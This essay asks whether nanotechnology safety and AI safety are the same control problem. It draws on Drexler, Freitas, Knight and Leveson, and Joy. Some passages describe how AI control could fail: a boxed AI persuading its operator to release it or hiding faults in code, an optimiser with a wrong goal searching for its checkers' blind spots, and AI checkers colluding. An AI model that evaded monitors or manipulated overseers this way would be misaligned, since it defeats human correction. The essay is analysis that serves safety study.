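# Are nanotechnology safety and AI safety the same control problem?

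## What "the same problem" can mean

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing that would build products by placing molecules with atomic precision. AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. The two subjects have been linked since 1986, when the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned about self-copying machines and thinking machines in the same chapter of *Engines of Creation*. Since then, some writers have held that both raise the same problem of keeping a powerful engineered system doing what its makers intend.

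Where research effort should go depends on whether the two problems are the same. If they are, the same research addresses both dangers, and a separate field of nanotechnology safety would waste scarce researchers. If they differ, relying on AI research to cover nanotechnology leaves a danger unaddressed, and an engineer who applies a reassuring result about replicating machines to AI may trust a safeguard that doesn't work there.

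### The machines and the terms

In this argument, "nanotechnology" means the assembler, a proposed molecular-scale device that builds structures under program control. Carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes also count as nanotechnology, but Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, distinguishes them from atomically precise manufacturing because they do not allow programmable manufacture of large structures. Drexler pictured the assembler as a box of about a million atoms with an arm a hundred atoms long, which would follow instructions on a molecular tape and bond small groups of atoms to a workpiece. Nobody has built one. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), placed the most advanced stage of the technology decades in the future.

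A replicator is any system that makes copies of itself, such as a bacterium, a computer virus or a self-copying machine. An assembler becomes a replicator when it has the instructions, parts and energy to build another assembler. Drexler expected that, in a good design, only the programming would distinguish a replicating system from an ordinary one. Grey goo is the scenario in which free-living artificial replicators consume the biosphere.

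In AI safety, the central term is *optimiser*, meaning a system that searches among possible actions for those that best achieve a goal, and so finds new routes when one is blocked. An optimiser need not be a mind. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) described a map on which all human minds fill a tiny circle within a far larger space of possible minds, which lies within a still larger space of optimisation processes. Natural selection belongs in this largest space but outside the space of minds, since it produces complex machinery without thinking.

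Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. The control problem is wider. It is the problem of making a powerful system do what its makers intend, and stay correctable, when failure may be irreversible. A careless definition can decide in advance whether nanotechnology safety is the same problem. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) collected nearly forty published formulations of the AI control problem and related ideas, then condensed them into a question about how humanity can stay safely in control "while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". That question excludes a mindless replicator by definition. In one of the collected formulations, an engineer named Chong describes the task as controlling controllers, which is in principle not very different from textbook control engineering.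 That description might well cover a replicator run by a small onboard computer.

Alignment has a formal version that shows the difficulty more sharply. Yampolskiy quotes it from a researcher named Worley. Let U_H(x) be the value a human H puts on an outcome x, and U_A(x) the value an AI system A puts on it. Then A is aligned with H over a set of outcomes if, for every pair x and y in the set,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

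In words, whenever the human ranks y at least as high as x, so does the machine. The definition needs a machine that ranks outcomes. An assembler following a tape doesn't, so there seems to be nothing to align. Describing the assembler as having a purpose wouldn't change this. Drexler observed that people can apply purpose, as shorthand, even to RNA molecules copying themselves in a test tube, but an RNA molecule's "preference" for copying is only a description of what it does, and a designer cannot change the preference without changing the chemistry.

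### The arithmetic of doubling

Fear of replicators rests on a short calculation by Drexler. He estimated that several arms of a million atoms each, a tape reader, chemical processors, and a simple computer of roughly 100 million atoms would total less than 150 million atoms. He rounded this up to a billion to leave a margin for error. A machine that size, placing a million atoms a second, would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or a little under 17 minutes, which is about as long as a fast bacterium takes to divide.

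If only the original machine did any building, ten hours would yield 36 copies. But every copy builds too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. Starting from one machine, the number after a time t is

N = 2^(t/τ),

where τ is the copying time. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which makes 36 doublings, and 2^36 is 68,719,476,736, or about 69 billion.

If the average atom weighs about as much as carbon, a billion-atom machine has a mass of some 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, and all 69 billion together weigh only about 1.4 milligrams. Twenty-nine or thirty more doublings, which take about eight hours, bring the mass to a tonne. Drexler's own figures reach a mass greater than the Earth's in under two days. The calculation is plainly unrealistic by then, and he immediately added that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before. But while growth continues at this rate, a defender who waits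 an hour faces about twelve times as many machines.

Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) tries to quantify what the doubling sum leaves out. Its figures are based on unbuilt designs, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. Freitas first estimated that a stripped-down replicator of 70 million atoms might copy itself in 100 seconds, faster than the doubling sum assumes. With no other limits, it could turn the carbon in all living things into more machines in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

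Raw materials and energy both limit replicators. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon by weight and ordinary rock about 0.03 per cent, so the biosphere is a much better source of material for a carbon-based replicator than the crust. Even in the biosphere, some elements are scarce. Sulphur was the scarcest relative to what the designs of the time required, and waiting for enough of it could lengthen the copying time by a factor of up to 41, though a better choice of materials might ease shortages of some other elements. Natural radioactivity in rock supplies hundreds of billions of times less power per cubic metre than a working nanomachine needs. Biomass contains less energy per unit volume than the diamond-like structures the replicators would build, so chemical energy alone might not be enough to convert all of it.

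The machines must also travel. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would need about 30 days to cover the globe from one release point, or six hours from ten thousand points spread evenly. The travel time is therefore quite reassuring about a laboratory accident, which has one release point, but very little reassurance against an attacker, who can arrange for ten thousand.

Waste heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumed that rearranging a kilogram of material would release about 100 megajoules. Replicators working slowly enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures would need some 20 months to finish, and faster ones would cause more warming and be detected sooner. He concluded that every scenario he examined allowed early detection, provided someone was monitoring for replicators. The last limit on his list is opposition, from living ecosystems and from humans ready to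 fight back, and he called human readiness the most important item. Freitas and Merkle (2004) also pointed out, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that standard growth scenarios assume that replicators never wear out, when a real one would probably break down after a finite number of copies.

### Copying and searching

A machine does not need to be intelligent to multiply as the doubling sum describes. A replicator with a fixed program is dangerous because of its numbers, and every copy does what the first one did. Suppose its designers make it depend on a synthetic "vitamin", a molecule that does not occur in nature and that only the laboratory supplies. When the vitamin runs out, sixty-nine billion escaped machines stop at the same step as a single one would, because none of them can do anything outside its program.

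A route planner in a car works differently. If a bridge is closed, the program returns the next-quickest way across the river, and if that road is closed too, it returns another. No programmer wrote these detours in advance. The program searches for a route to its goal, and a barrier only changes which route it finds. This is harmless when the goal is a street address, but if the goal is wrong, or nearly right but badly stated, each obstacle the operators put up works only until the search finds a way past it. The operators have to find those routes before the machine does.

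The difference matters for testing. If a fixed program behaves safely in a given environment, every faithful copy will behave safely in the same environment. A test of an optimiser covers only the routes it took during the test, and it may take others later.

The boundary is not clean, though, because a population of replicators can carry out a search even if no individual machine searches for anything. Copying errors that pass to the next generation create variation, and scarcity creates selection. Together they make a slow, wasteful search of the kind on Yudkowsky's map. Drexler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, contrasted creatures that learn only by acting and keeping what works with animals that first try an action out on an internal model. The difference matters for safety because an inspector might find the broken machines that an evolving population's failures leave behind,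 whereas a planner can discard a thousand bad ideas without leaving any trace outside itself. AI software is also easy to copy, so a single system can present both dangers at once.

People can also search for ways past defences. A replicator that runs a very simple program may have an inventive designer who studies the defences and releases a new version each month. Peterson and colleagues thought deliberate abuse of advanced nanotechnology was a greater worry than accidents. Saying that a danger "involves intelligence" therefore doesn't specify whether the intelligence is in the technology or in the people using it, and much of the disagreement about whether the two problems are the same depends on that distinction.

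### Four claims and what each would have to prove

The boldest version of the idea is the reduction claim, that nanotechnology is dangerous only because of the intelligence in it, so AI safety already covers it. A supporter has to show that no replicator running a fixed program could do irreversible harm on a global scale, even if a capable and malicious person designed it. They also have to define intelligence beforehand, since calling any successful replicator "intelligent" afterward would make the claim true by definition and therefore useless. An opponent needs only one credible counterexample. Drexler's artificial "plants", which would crowd out real vegetation with leaves no more efficient than solar cells, are a candidate, because nothing in their description requires planning. Much depends on whether the claim is about catastrophe or human extinction, which would be far harder for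 a mindless machine to cause.

The evolution claim is that AI and replicating machines escape control in the same way, through variation and selection. Its supporters must show both that engineered replicators would evolve, which requires errors that are heritable, survivable and occasionally useful, and that AI systems go wrong by the same process. An opponent needs to refute only one of these. They might argue that error-correcting codes with enough redundancy can make lasting mutations as rare as a designer wants, or that an AI system can pursue the wrong goal from its first day of operation, before there is any population for selection to act on.

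The shared-remedy claim is that both dangers call for the same defences or institutions, whatever their causes. Peterson and colleagues argue along these lines that a world safe from advanced nanotechnological attack would already be safe from biological attack, and that a world safe from artificial general intelligence would already be safe from cyber attack. Neither point connects nanotechnology to AI. The connection is secure computing, which they think both defences need. That includes any active shield, Drexler's name for an automated defence that would detect and destroy dangerous replicators as an immune system does. A supporter must therefore show that secure computing provides a large part of the defence against each danger. An opponent can accept that both defences need it and reply that the need is too general to make the two problems one, much as hospitals and banks both need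 reliable electricity. A stronger reply would be that a defence built against fixed programs fails when the attacker searches for holes.

The AI-first claim is that the problems differ, but that solving AI safety would largely solve nanotechnology safety, and not the reverse. Yudkowsky wrote in an early mailing-list post that AI was "much less risky than nanotechnology" and that humanity's survival depended on AI coming first. Supporters of the claim have to show that a well-aligned AI could hold off dangerous replicators, that it would exist before they did, and that whoever ran it would use it for that purpose. Opponents can dispute this timing or question what "aligned" means. An AI system that does what its user intends will help a malicious user design a replicator, so alignment in that narrow sense might make the nanotechnology problem worse.

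One of these claims can be true while another is false. Someone who rejects the reduction claim can still accept the AI-first claim, and the shared-remedy claim could be true even if replicators never evolve.

### Moving a safeguard from one system to the other

A practical way to compare the two problems is to ask whether a safeguard that works on one kind of system also works on the other, and why. If the problems are the same in any sense an engineer could use, safeguards should transfer. When one doesn't, the reason it fails shows how the problems differ better than general talk about powerful technology can.

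The AI counterpart of the vitamin would be dependence on something the system's operators control, such as a particular data centre. This safeguard works on a program that cannot look elsewhere. A capable optimiser might rent other computers or persuade someone to supply them, so it would stay dependent only as long as the operators could foresee and block the substitutes. The safeguard therefore transfers to weak AI systems but becomes less reliable as they get better at searching for alternatives.

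Yampolskiy's survey divides methods of AI control into two families. Capability control limits what a system can do, with restricted environments, shut-off mechanisms and trip wires. Motivational control tries to build a system that does not want to cause harm. Sealed containers are a form of capability control, and Drexler thought that containing simple replicators "seems no great challenge", because they would be neither intelligent nor designed to escape. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure for a superintelligent system. Motivational control cannot be applied to a tape-driven assembler, which has no motives to shape, but it might still be very valuable in an AI system asked to design one.

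## 1986: Drexler treats replicators and thinking machines together

Drexler opens chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, "Engines of Destruction", by naming replicating assemblers and thinking machines as basic threats to people and to life on Earth. Neither existed when he wrote it, and much of the chapter discusses what engineers and governments could do in advance. Freitas and Merkle credit the book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale replicators. Drexler also meant some of those safeguards for AI, so the chapter is an early attempt to see how far one set of precautions can cover both technologies.

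### The parallel argument

Drexler argued that evolution is limited because every organism builds itself with DNA, RNA and the ribosomes that make proteins. Assemblers would be able to build everything ribosomes build and much more, so he thought a replicator based on them could do all that life does and more. He compared this with early transistor computers, which soon beat the best vacuum-tube machines because their parts were better. He thought brains were similarly limited, and that engineers would eventually build hardware that runs patterns of thought faster than any mammal's nerve cells can.

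Drexler also thought both technologies could displace existing life. Replicators with better parts could outcompete living things for light and raw materials. AI systems that outthink whole societies could gather enough knowledge and power to push people aside, depending on their natures and goals. He added that the winner in either case would be better only at competing, and that a biosphere's worth of grey goo might be less interesting than one species of crabgrass.

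Drexler expected governments to lead in both fields because they have always paid for technologies that extend their military power. A state with replicating assemblers could produce weapons within days, or release programmable "germs". A state with advanced AI would have tireless weapon designers and strategists, and AI systems able to build better AI systems might bring an unpredictable jump in capability. Drexler worried about repression as much as war. States have so far needed people as workers and soldiers, and a government that no longer needed them might well discard most of its population.

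The first and last steps apply to both technologies in much the same sense, but they establish little about control, because aircraft also surpass anything evolution produced and states also use them as instruments of power. The danger depends on displacement, and that step differs between the two technologies. A replicator crowds out a fern by using the sunlight the fern needs, and it would do so whatever anyone thought its purpose was. Drexler made displacement by AI conditional on the system's nature and goals, a condition he had no reason to apply to replicators. Making a replicator safe means changing what it can do, while making an AI system safe also means getting right what it tries to do.

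### Redundancy and the bridge

Redundancy, which means building in more parts than the job needs, is the most general safeguard in the chapter. Drexler explained it with a suspension bridge.

Suppose a bridge needs five intact cables to stay up. Each cable has a 1 in 365 chance of snapping on any given day, the cables break independently, and a crew replaces broken ones overnight. With exactly five cables, the bridge collapses at the first break, after 73 days on average. With six, it collapses only if at least two break on the same day. There are 15 pairs of cables, and each pair has a (1/365)² chance of breaking on a given day, so the bridge has about a 1 in 8,900 chance of collapsing each day and lasts about 24 years on average.

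A bridge with N cables falls when a day's breaks leave only four. If p is the chance that one cable breaks in a day, then

daily chance of collapse ≈ C(N, 4) × p^(N−4),

where C(N, 4) is the number of ways to choose the four survivors. Each added cable makes the bridge last somewhere between 120 and 220 times longer. Ten cables give about 30 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. The figures printed in Drexler's book differ from these, and its web edition flags the error, but his point survives the correction. A little extra material buys an enormous gain in reliability.

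If all the cables also shared a single cause of failure, such as a mistake in the original load calculation, and it had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each day, it would take a million days on average, or about 2,700 years, to occur.

| Cables | Average life, independent breaks only | Average life with the shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 days | 73 days |
| 6 | 24 years | 24 years |
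| 7 | 3,800 years | 1,600 years |
| 8 | 700,000 years | 2,700 years |
| 9 | 140 million years | 2,700 years |
| 10 | 30 billion years | 2,700 years |

With six cables, the shared cause is too rare to notice. From the eighth cable onward, it causes nearly every collapse, and adding more cables does no good. An engineer who tested the cables one at a time, without considering what they had in common, would predict a lifetime of 30 billion years, which is about ten million times too long.

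An intelligent opponent is worse than a shared flaw, because a flaw at least causes failures at random. A saboteur who can cut one cable in a night can probably cut ten, and will choose which night, so the probability p that the calculation depends on no longer describes anything.

Drexler knew that redundancy works best when the parts are independent. Engineers who want reliable transport between two islands, he wrote, should build two bridges of different design, well apart, and then add a tunnel, a ferry and a pair of airports, rather than keep adding cables to one bridge.

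He also applied redundancy to replicators. A machine that carries several copies of its instructions, and compares them before building anything, can correct an error that radiation causes in one copy. The arithmetic is the same as for cables, because a lasting mutation needs matching damage in several copies at once. This protects well against random mutation but not against a designer's mistake, which every copy contains. If random damage altered the mistake in one copy, the repair machinery would restore it.

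### Programs that fail together

For design mistakes, Drexler instead proposed design diversity. He pointed to work on N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, where several programmers solved the same problem separately and a computer ran their programs in parallel and had them vote on the answer. This is the software equivalent of having a bridge, a tunnel and a ferry across the same river. It matters more for AI than any other safeguard in the chapter because AI systems are software.

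The method depends on the assumption that programs written separately will fail independently. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in January 1986, the year Drexler's book came out. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students worked alone and produced 27 programs. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further test cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

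Six of the programs never failed, and each was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests two or more programs failed together, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would produce, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. About half the faults the researchers found affected more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the results. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes on the same parts.

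By a rough estimate from the published counts, an average program from the set was wrong about 700 times in a million. In a group of three programs picked at random, two or more would have been wrong about 37 times in a million. Voting therefore makes the system about nineteen times more reliable, a worthwhile gain, but if failures were independent, there would have been only about one such failure in a million. A vote among all 27 programs would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson said that the method might still be useful and that their result covered only one application. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that the experiment had tested a single hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent.

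The million tests were random, but an enemy would choose radar patterns deliberately. An enemy who discovered a pattern that made two programs out of three fail would send it every time, so a fault that occurred 37 times in a million tests would occur whenever the enemy wanted.

Longer testing cannot settle the matter either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability life-critical systems need. If the target is one failure in a billion hours of use, a single machine would have to run for about 114,000 years before its testers could expect to see one failure, and they would be looking for rare joint failures. A replicator that might consume the biosphere, or an AI system that might escape correction, surely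 has a lower tolerable failure rate than an aircraft.

### Keeping replicators harmless

Several of Drexler's other safeguards are meant only for replicators, and most of these depend on the designer's freedom to leave things out. A living cell has survival skills because its ancestors needed them, but an engineer who designs a replicator from scratch can omit both those skills and the capacity to evolve. Drexler noted that random changes to ordinary computer programs nearly always make them fail. Such changes seldom produce small, useful differences, so selection has few useful variations to preserve.

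A designer can also make replicators depend on special nutrients, such as the synthetic "vitamin" already described, or on bizarre conditions found only in a laboratory. A replication counter could also stop a line of machines after a set number of generations. Each new machine must receive the counter reduced by one, or every copy would start with a full allowance. One machine with a counter set to 40 could leave at most 2^40 descendants, about a trillion, which would together weigh about 22 milligrams at Drexler's estimate of a billion atoms apiece. A counter set to 70 would permit more than 20 tonnes. The safeguard is sound if the designer chooses a sensible limit and uses redundancy to protect the counter from damage.

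These measures, together with simple replicators' lack of intelligence, explain why Drexler was relaxed about accidents. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) recalled describing sensibly built replicating assemblers as "useful but harmless". He added that further study had shown they were unnecessary, since a desktop nanofactory would be simpler and more efficient.

Counters and vitamins protect people only from machines whose makers install them. Drexler proposed two paired devices that would let everyone else benefit from assemblers without being able to build dangerous ones.

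A limited assembler makes only what its manufacturer programmed it to make. It copies itself a fixed number of times or not at all, and an owner without special tools cannot reprogram it. Households could own any number of these machines, and none would build a dangerous replicator unless it had instructions for one. Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers they could program freely, so Drexler imagined a sealed assembler laboratory for them, about the size of a thumb, that plugs into a computer. At its centre is a working space no wider than a human hair, with room for millions of assemblers. The space is surrounded by layers of sensors, a small demolition charge and a shell of diamond composite strong enough to contain the blast. Any attempt to break in or out sets off the charge, which destroys everything inside. Fine wires carry power and signals through the wall. A user can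 build and test anything in the laboratory, including a voracious replicator, but only information comes out. After a public review of a design's safety, a manufacturer can program limited assemblers to produce it.

Neither device carries over well to AI. The counterpart of a limited assembler would be a program restricted to a list of tasks. That restriction is easy to define for a chess program but much harder for a system that is useful because it is general, since the skill needed to find and repair flaws in a computer network can also be used to find flaws to exploit.

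The sealed laboratory fails for a more basic reason: an AI system acts through information. The laboratory is safe for replicators because the harm they do is physical, so its walls can contain them while letting out useful information about them. An AI system's useful and harmful outputs leave through the same channel. A sealed computer that lets out only text can still give bad advice, supply a program with a hidden fault, or persuade its operator to open the box. Blocking the text would prevent these harms but also make the system useless.

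### Thieves, rivals and software

Drexler thought that whoever led the field could easily make assemblers harmless. He saw keeping other people from stealing and abusing them as a different and greater problem, because it would be a contest with intelligent opponents. He thus distinguishes machines that do only what their instructions specify from people, who look for ways around restrictions, although he does not describe this as a difference between nanotechnology and AI. Advanced AI systems belong with the people in this distinction, even though the book presents AI and replicators as twin dangers.

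Drexler intended his tactics against theft only to buy time. Handing out safe versions would reduce the incentive to steal dangerous ones or develop them independently. The leading developers could also destroy their records of how they made the first assemblers, so that rivals would have to repeat the work.

Drexler thought a worldwide ban on either technology would work no better. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large plants, so a treaty can define them and inspectors can look for them. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small, profitable steps with no natural stopping point, and ordinary computing leads to AI in the same way. Inspectors would also have little to find, since dangerous replicators are microscopic and AI software is intangible. A hacker in a basement might be close to a breakthrough without anyone knowing.

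The objection to bans applies to both technologies, but less evenly than Drexler suggested. Building the first assembler requires a laboratory and years of practical chemistry, which inspectors can watch. Once AI software exists, a thief needs only a copy and a computer to run it. A counter can limit how many times a replicator reproduces because the counter is part of the machine that does the copying. But a computer can copy a program like any other file, and a counter inside the file can't prevent that.

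### The active shield

If neither theft-proofing nor treaties can stop others from eventually building dangerous replicators, there must be a defence against the replicators once they exist. Drexler proposed the active shield, which he pictured as nanomachines spread through the environment.

Drexler admitted that nobody could yet describe either the threats or the shields, so he argued for shields by analogy. Cells defend themselves against viruses, organisms against bacteria, and societies against criminals and invaders. After a billion years, molecular machines still hold off molecular replicators. Defenders tend to have prepared positions, local knowledge and larger reserves, and Drexler saw no reason why assemblers should take those advantages away. He also argued that the first power to develop assemblers would probably have an overwhelming lead and could stop rivals from catching up,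 so the shield would face only what an attacker could gather in secret. If that power also had automated engineering systems that worked a million times faster than people, one year of their work would give the shield a million years' head start. Competitors would test threats against shields inside sealed laboratories, and the most promising designs would go on to trials in Earthlike environments in space.

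The analogy with immunity has a weakness that Drexler didn't explore. He conceded that failures have been common, but he didn't examine why species survive them. When an immune system fails, one animal dies and others survive to continue the species. The biological record shows that defence often works across many trials, but a planetary shield would have to work in its only trial because there is only one biosphere.

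The million-year head start depends on automated engineers to design the shield, and these would be among the most powerful AI systems in the book. If they are untrustworthy, so is the shield, and nobody could check a million years' worth of engineering by hand. Drexler's best defence against replicators therefore depends on someone having already solved much of the AI control problem, though he did not argue that this had to come first.

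In chapter 12, Drexler extended the idea to conventional arms, with a space-based system that would fire only at massive flights of missiles, regardless of who launched them. It would be a hazard to any attacker, like a mountain range in earlier wars, and would take no daily orders from anyone's generals. A commander couldn't turn such a shield on a rival, but its owners also couldn't order it to change if they found a mistake in it. Solving the control problem requires a system that stays correctable, whereas Drexler's shield is reassuring to an enemy partly because its owners can't correct it. The idea has lasted, and the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* presents a "multipolar" version.

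### From institutions to AI systems

For AI itself, Drexler proposed systems of many parts that check one another. He supported this with the same kind of analogy, noting that scientific method keeps bad ideas in check and courts restrain other institutions. These examples, he wrote, suggest "that AI systems can control AI systems".

Drexler gives the reasoning for this step in chapter 12. He argues that redundancy makes institutions reliable, so erratic people of limited competence can form a stable and competent organisation. For example, a dozen people had walked on the Moon, although no single person had ever known how to get there. He adds that the press and the research community watch the bureaucracies, and that liberal democracies live with governments physically able to kill their citizens because those governments are fairly tame.

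This argument has some merit. A judge doesn't have to be cleverer than the lawyers in court, and a checking program may likewise be able to detect a more capable system's lies. AI designers also have options that the framers of constitutions never had. They can run a checker a thousand times on the same evidence, or give it no memory and no contact with the system it inspects.

Institutions restrain each other because the people in them want and notice different things. If a newspaper's staff came from the ministry it reported on, had the same schooling and hoped for the same promotions, few readers would rely on it. The same reasoning therefore applies to AI systems only if they differ in their goals and in what they detect.

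In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight and Leveson study with AI coding agents in place of students. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the two sets of results. The agents came from five vendors and wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three programming languages. Individually, these programs seem to have been more reliable than the students', but they too failed together far more often than chance would explain. If failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about six inputs out of a million in Pascal and in Rust, and the actual counts were 426 and 424. In Python the expected count was 57 and the actual count was 424. Joint failures were therefore about seven times the expected number in Python and seventy times in Pascal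 and Rust, compared with roughly ten times for the students.

Different companies had built the agents, so the results are evidence against the idea that buying checkers from several vendors will make them independent. The counts were almost identical across the three languages, which suggests the agents shared mistakes about the problem itself. Still, Ron and colleagues also found that groups of AI-written programs were more reliable on average than single ones, which agrees with the result for human-written programs. Writing a geometry program is very different from policing another AI system, so the size of the effect may not carry over even if its direction does.

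None of the agents in the experiment was trying to get a wrong answer past the others. An optimiser with a wrong goal would have a reason to look for the cases its checkers all miss, and it might find them much faster than random testing does. It might also find that some of its checkers share its goal. Human institutions guard against such collusion by rotating auditors and separating powers. These defences work on people, who can't copy themselves and find it hard to conspire without leaving a trail, but two copies of one AI system might reach the same decision without communicating.

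Even a perfect balance among AI systems would not ensure that they do what people intend, which leaves a gap in Drexler's argument. If their makers gave them all the same badly stated goal, each could inspect the others and miss the error.

Knight and Leveson suggested that software designers borrow a method from hardware designers, who don't rely on chance to make their backups different. Hardware designers work out how one cause could make several parts fail, then change the designs to remove that cause. Applied to AI, this would mean choosing checkers that fail on different inputs, and measuring whether they do. Such measurement can find shared blind spots that turn up fairly often but, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave, not the rarest ones, which an opponent would look for.

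## 1987 to 2004: Nanotechnologists design out the free-living replicator

The assembler Drexler described in 1986 carried everything it needed to copy itself, including a tape of instructions and a computer to read it. Over the next eighteen years, Drexler and a few colleagues examined which parts of that design a manufacturer would want. They concluded that a useful machine needs very few of the abilities that would let it replicate uncontrollably, and that nobody was likely to build grey goo by accident.

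### Moving the instructions outside the machine

Living cells carry their own plans, and so did the self-copying machines in early designs. Freitas and Merkle point out that a machine can copy itself without carrying its plans. A 1980 NASA study of a self-replicating factory on the Moon had already noted that workers on Earth could send the factory its instructions. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked with Drexler at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, developed this idea for molecular machines under the name "broadcast architecture".

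A single ordinary computer holds the plans, calculates each movement and sends it as a signal, such as a pulse of pressure in the surrounding fluid, to a large number of tiny constructors. Each constructor has an arm and just enough machinery to recognise a few commands, such as an order to move the arm one nanometre to the left. Freitas and Merkle quote an early description of these devices as "gutless wonders". All the constructors carry out each command together, so a thousand of them build a thousand copies of the planned object. When that object is another constructor, their number doubles, but there is still only one computer. A constructor that drifts out of range receives no more commands and stops.

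The change also makes a constructor faster to copy. Drexler estimated in 1986 that the onboard computer accounted for about 100 million of the assembler's 150 million atoms. At a million atoms a second, a machine without the computer could copy itself in about 50 seconds instead of 150, plus a little time to build the parts that receive signals. Operators can also switch every constructor to a new product at once by changing the broadcast.

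Freitas and Merkle compare the arrangement to a living cell, whose nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes. The ribosomes build proteins from these messages, and none of them contains the plan of the cell. But a virus can take over a cell by supplying its own messages, which the ribosomes also follow. A constructor would likewise follow instructions from anyone who could send it the right signals. The design makes a stray machine harmless but does not reduce the power of whoever controls the transmitter.

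This safeguard is hard to apply to AI, because an AI system would fill the role of the computer in the design, not the arm. The constructor is safe because all the decisions are made elsewhere, and people want AI systems to make decisions. If an untrustworthy AI system ran the transmitter, the constructors' inability to act on their own would not protect anyone.

### Artificial diets and the Foresight guidelines

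A machine can also depend on its makers for raw materials. Drexler's synthetic "vitamin" was one such material, and later designs extended the idea to everything the machine builds with. The assembler that Freitas and Merkle proposed would get its carbon from simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, so it would not compete with living things for carbon. Its designers have no reason to include the equipment it would need to break down the many complicated molecules in leaves.

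A machine that needs both a broadcast and a special diet has two safeguards that fail for different reasons, so they are more like Drexler's bridge and tunnel than a bridge with an extra cable. A single cause would defeat both only if a designer decided to leave them out.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, turned these ideas into rules. Its members discussed regulation through the 1990s, and a workshop led to the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology of 1999–2000. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, compare them to the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, which biologists had used to regulate themselves since the 1970s.

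The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. To prevent this, the guidelines recommend making devices depend on artificial fuels or vitamins, making them depend on broadcasts, and programming them with termination dates. Replicating systems should also leave an audit trail. The guidelines would restrict the tools for developing molecular machines to people who accepted the rules, but leave most finished products open to everyone. Enforcement would rely mainly on legal liability and commercial pressure, such as cheaper insurance for companies that complied.

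One of the technical rules is meant to keep replicators from evolving. It calls for encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles the whole of it. Without encryption, one wrong instruction leaves the rest intact, and the result may be a slightly different machine that still works, which natural selection could then act on. The same error in a suitably encrypted blueprint makes it decode into noise, so no working machine results.

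A developer could protect an AI system's stored file from copying errors in a similar way, but this would do little for safety, because a perfect copy of a system with the wrong goal has the same wrong goal. The encryption rule is therefore a good answer to the evolution claim about replicators, but it barely addresses the fear of an optimiser with the wrong goal.

The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines perhaps slightly too cautious, though he noted that they could be relaxed later, as biologists had relaxed theirs. The guidelines briefly influenced American legislation. In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, covering self-replicating machines, encryption and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The study required by the final law covered only whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

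### Joy's common factor

In April 2000 the fear of replicators reached a much larger public. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are all dangerous because their products can copy themselves. He observed that one self-copying machine can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Bill Joy was the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable.

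He added that the three technologies put this power within reach of small groups. Unlike the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, they might require only knowledge, which anyone can copy, and companies were developing them for profit in ordinary laboratories.

Joy found Drexler's safeguards naive. He thought an active shield might develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was meant to protect, and that shields against the other two technologies would be just as dangerous. He saw relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous lines of research, as the only realistic course. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 made an international rule. He wanted inspections on a larger scale than any before, and scientists willing to report violations even if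 it ended their careers.

Self-replication explains Joy's fear of nanotechnology much better than it explains his fear of AI. The passage that first alarmed him came from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. It describes people handing more and more decisions to intelligent machines until they depend on them too much to switch them off. Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robotic industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not pay it. People could lose control in either way to machines that never copied themselves. Joy dismissed copying within computer networks as a nuisance that would at worst take down a network. To make self-replication the common factor, he had to suppose that an intelligent robot would soon make evolved copies of itself, which he called a small step.

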